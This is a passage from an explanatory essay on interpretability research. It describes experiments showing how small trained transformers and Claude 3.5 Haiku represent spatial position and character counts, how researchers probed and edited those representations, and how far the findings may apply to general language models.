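Baumgartner and colleagues had the model complete a loop. After "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", for example, the next cell must be "aa". For the ablation, they set the activations at every direction word except the latest to zero, at the input to one layer at a time. On loops of 4 to 12 moves, accuracy was close to zero when they did this in the early layers, and 100 per cent when they did it at layer 8 or later.

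By layer 8, then, the model has copied what it needs from the earlier direction words to other tokens. The near-zero accuracy in early layers is weaker evidence, because it could be partly due to damage from the zero ablation.

The model may now rely on the coordinates, which become fully decodable at the same layer. But any other record of the route that was complete by layer 8 would give the same result, because the experiment removed the source of the coordinates rather than the coordinates themselves. To test the coordinates directly, an experimenter could project out the two coordinate directions at layer 8, or replace one cell's coordinates with another's and see whether the model names the cell that would now be next.

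They ran one patching experiment on the directions. They took the output of layer 1's attention at a direction word in one walk and inserted it at the direction word in a second walk. In 97.4 per cent of trials, the model named the cell that lay in the inserted direction on the second walk's grid. In 2.2 per cent, it gave the first walk's answer. So the patch mostly carried an instruction like "go north", which later layers applied to the current position, and rarely carried a finished answer.

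The model uses different methods on different prompts. After two or three steps, it predicted a valid move every time, largely by favouring a return to the previous cell. Its accuracy fell to 71 per cent at around 11 steps and recovered to over 96 per cent beyond 30, when this bias had almost disappeared. From layer 2 onwards, the model could also solve two-move loops without the earlier direction words. Testing only short walks might therefore suggest that the model doesn't use a map.

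### Counting characters in a line of text

Anthropic's line-break study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025), examines a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than a specially trained one. It looks at how the model continues text whose lines have a fixed maximum width, which is common in old emails, source code and legal documents. The model isn't told how many characters each token contains, so it has to track its horizontal position by itself.

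In the main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, and the last one ends with "also called" at character 42. The next word would fit if it were "tin", which would end at character 46, but "aluminum" would end at 51, so the model should start a new line.

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the activations don't follow a straight line as the count rises. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variation.

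The curve helps the model compare its position with the width of the line. A simplified version with a circle shows how. Put the count $i$ at angle $i\theta$ and the line width $k$ at angle $k\theta$, and let an attention head rotate the count by an extra $\varepsilon\theta$. The dot product of the two vectors is then

$$\cos\big(\theta\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

which is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. If both numbers lay on a straight line instead, their product would simply keep growing with the count, with no peak near the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something like this rotation in Claude. Before it, the best-matching directions for count and width had a cosine of about 0.25, and after it the figure was close to 1. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

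Ablating the leading directions of the count subspace at one early layer had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break. The baseline was ablating random subspaces of the same size. The ten-context lists for Llama-2's space neurons had no such comparison.

Then they edited the count. They subtracted the average activation for the true count, 42, and added the average for another count $c$:

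$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{42} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_c$$

They did this in three adjacent layers at the last two tokens, keeping the two counts six characters apart so they stayed consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. A similar edit to the two-dimensional representation of the number of characters remaining also changed the prediction. The paper shows the size of these effects in graphs.

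A direction that merely promoted line breaks might also pass the ablation test, so it helps to check whether the model's answer depends on the length of the next word. "Aluminum" with its full stop and the space before it takes ten characters, so a model that uses the edited count should switch to a line break at about $c = 41$. For "tin", it should switch at about 46. Gurnee and colleagues describe the sweep for the aluminum prompt, and repeating it with tin would be a good check. Their other evidence on this point comes from features late in the model that become active only when the next word won't fit.

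The researchers also used their account to predict a failure. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line disrupted the prediction of a line break. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that severely disrupted the prediction were mainly symbols from code. Strings that received more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. Because this test changes only the text, it avoids the problem of abnormal activations, though an odd symbol could also affect the prediction in other ways.

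How much a model needs its count representation may depend on the length of the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that zeroing a helix-shaped part of this representation at layer 5 had little effect within the main range, but the line-break error grew as lines became wider. Perhaps the removed part was not the whole representation, or later layers could recover the count more easily for shorter lines.

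### From trained players to general language models

Two small models, Othello-GPT and the Manhattan model, learned spatial representations from sequences of tokens and used them. Othello-GPT represented the board and the Manhattan model represented compass directions, though neither was given this information directly. This is evidence against the claim that next-token prediction can produce only surface statistics, but it doesn't show that every model trained on spatial data will do the same, or that a language model will.

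The training data made a large difference even among similar models. Baumgartner and colleagues trained two versions of their model to find shortest paths instead of continuing random walks. When they removed the earlier direction words, accuracy in these versions recovered gradually over the layers, with no sudden change at layer 8. Beckmann and colleagues found that a Manhattan model trained on shortest routes had reliably decodable representations for only 12.7 per cent of intersections, compared with 99.6 per cent after training on random walks. The shortest-route model still had a working compass, with a median steering error of 25.8 degrees, so a model can evidently learn which way to go without a good map of where it is. Ordinary text resembles neither random walks nor shortest routes, so it is unclear which result is the better guide to language models.

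A board game also puts unusually strong pressure on a model to track positions, because every prediction in Othello depends on the board. In ordinary text, a city's latitude affects the next word only occasionally, and often knowing the country would be enough to predict it. Beckmann and colleagues point out that their world has a finite number of states and that each move has a definite result, neither of which is true of most places that people write about.

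Claude's line breaking is the best evidence that similar mechanisms exist in a general model, but it may be a favourable case. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the clarity of their results partly to the model's skill at a task that is very common in its training data. They recommend studying tasks that come naturally to the model rather than tasks that seem natural to researchers. Moving an agent around a text grid is more like a task that seems natural to researchers, which may be one reason silencing position units had so little effect in Martorell's experiment.

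An edit may fail because researchers chose a variable that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first tried probing and patching without features, because they were looking for variables of this kind. The linear probes for black and white discs failed for a similar reason. In both cases, an edit along the first direction the researchers tried would probably have done little, and they might have taken this as evidence that the model doesn't track position. Failed edits of latitude in a language model could have the same explanation, since the model may not represent places in terms of latitude and longitude, which are our way of describing them.

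Li and colleagues suggested studying language models whose training text included game transcripts, as an intermediate step between the two kinds of model. An experimenter could give such a model a list of Othello moves, change one disc in its activations, and score its next move against the edited board. The answer would be as easy to check as it was for Othello-GPT, but the model would have learned Othello from only a small part of its training text.
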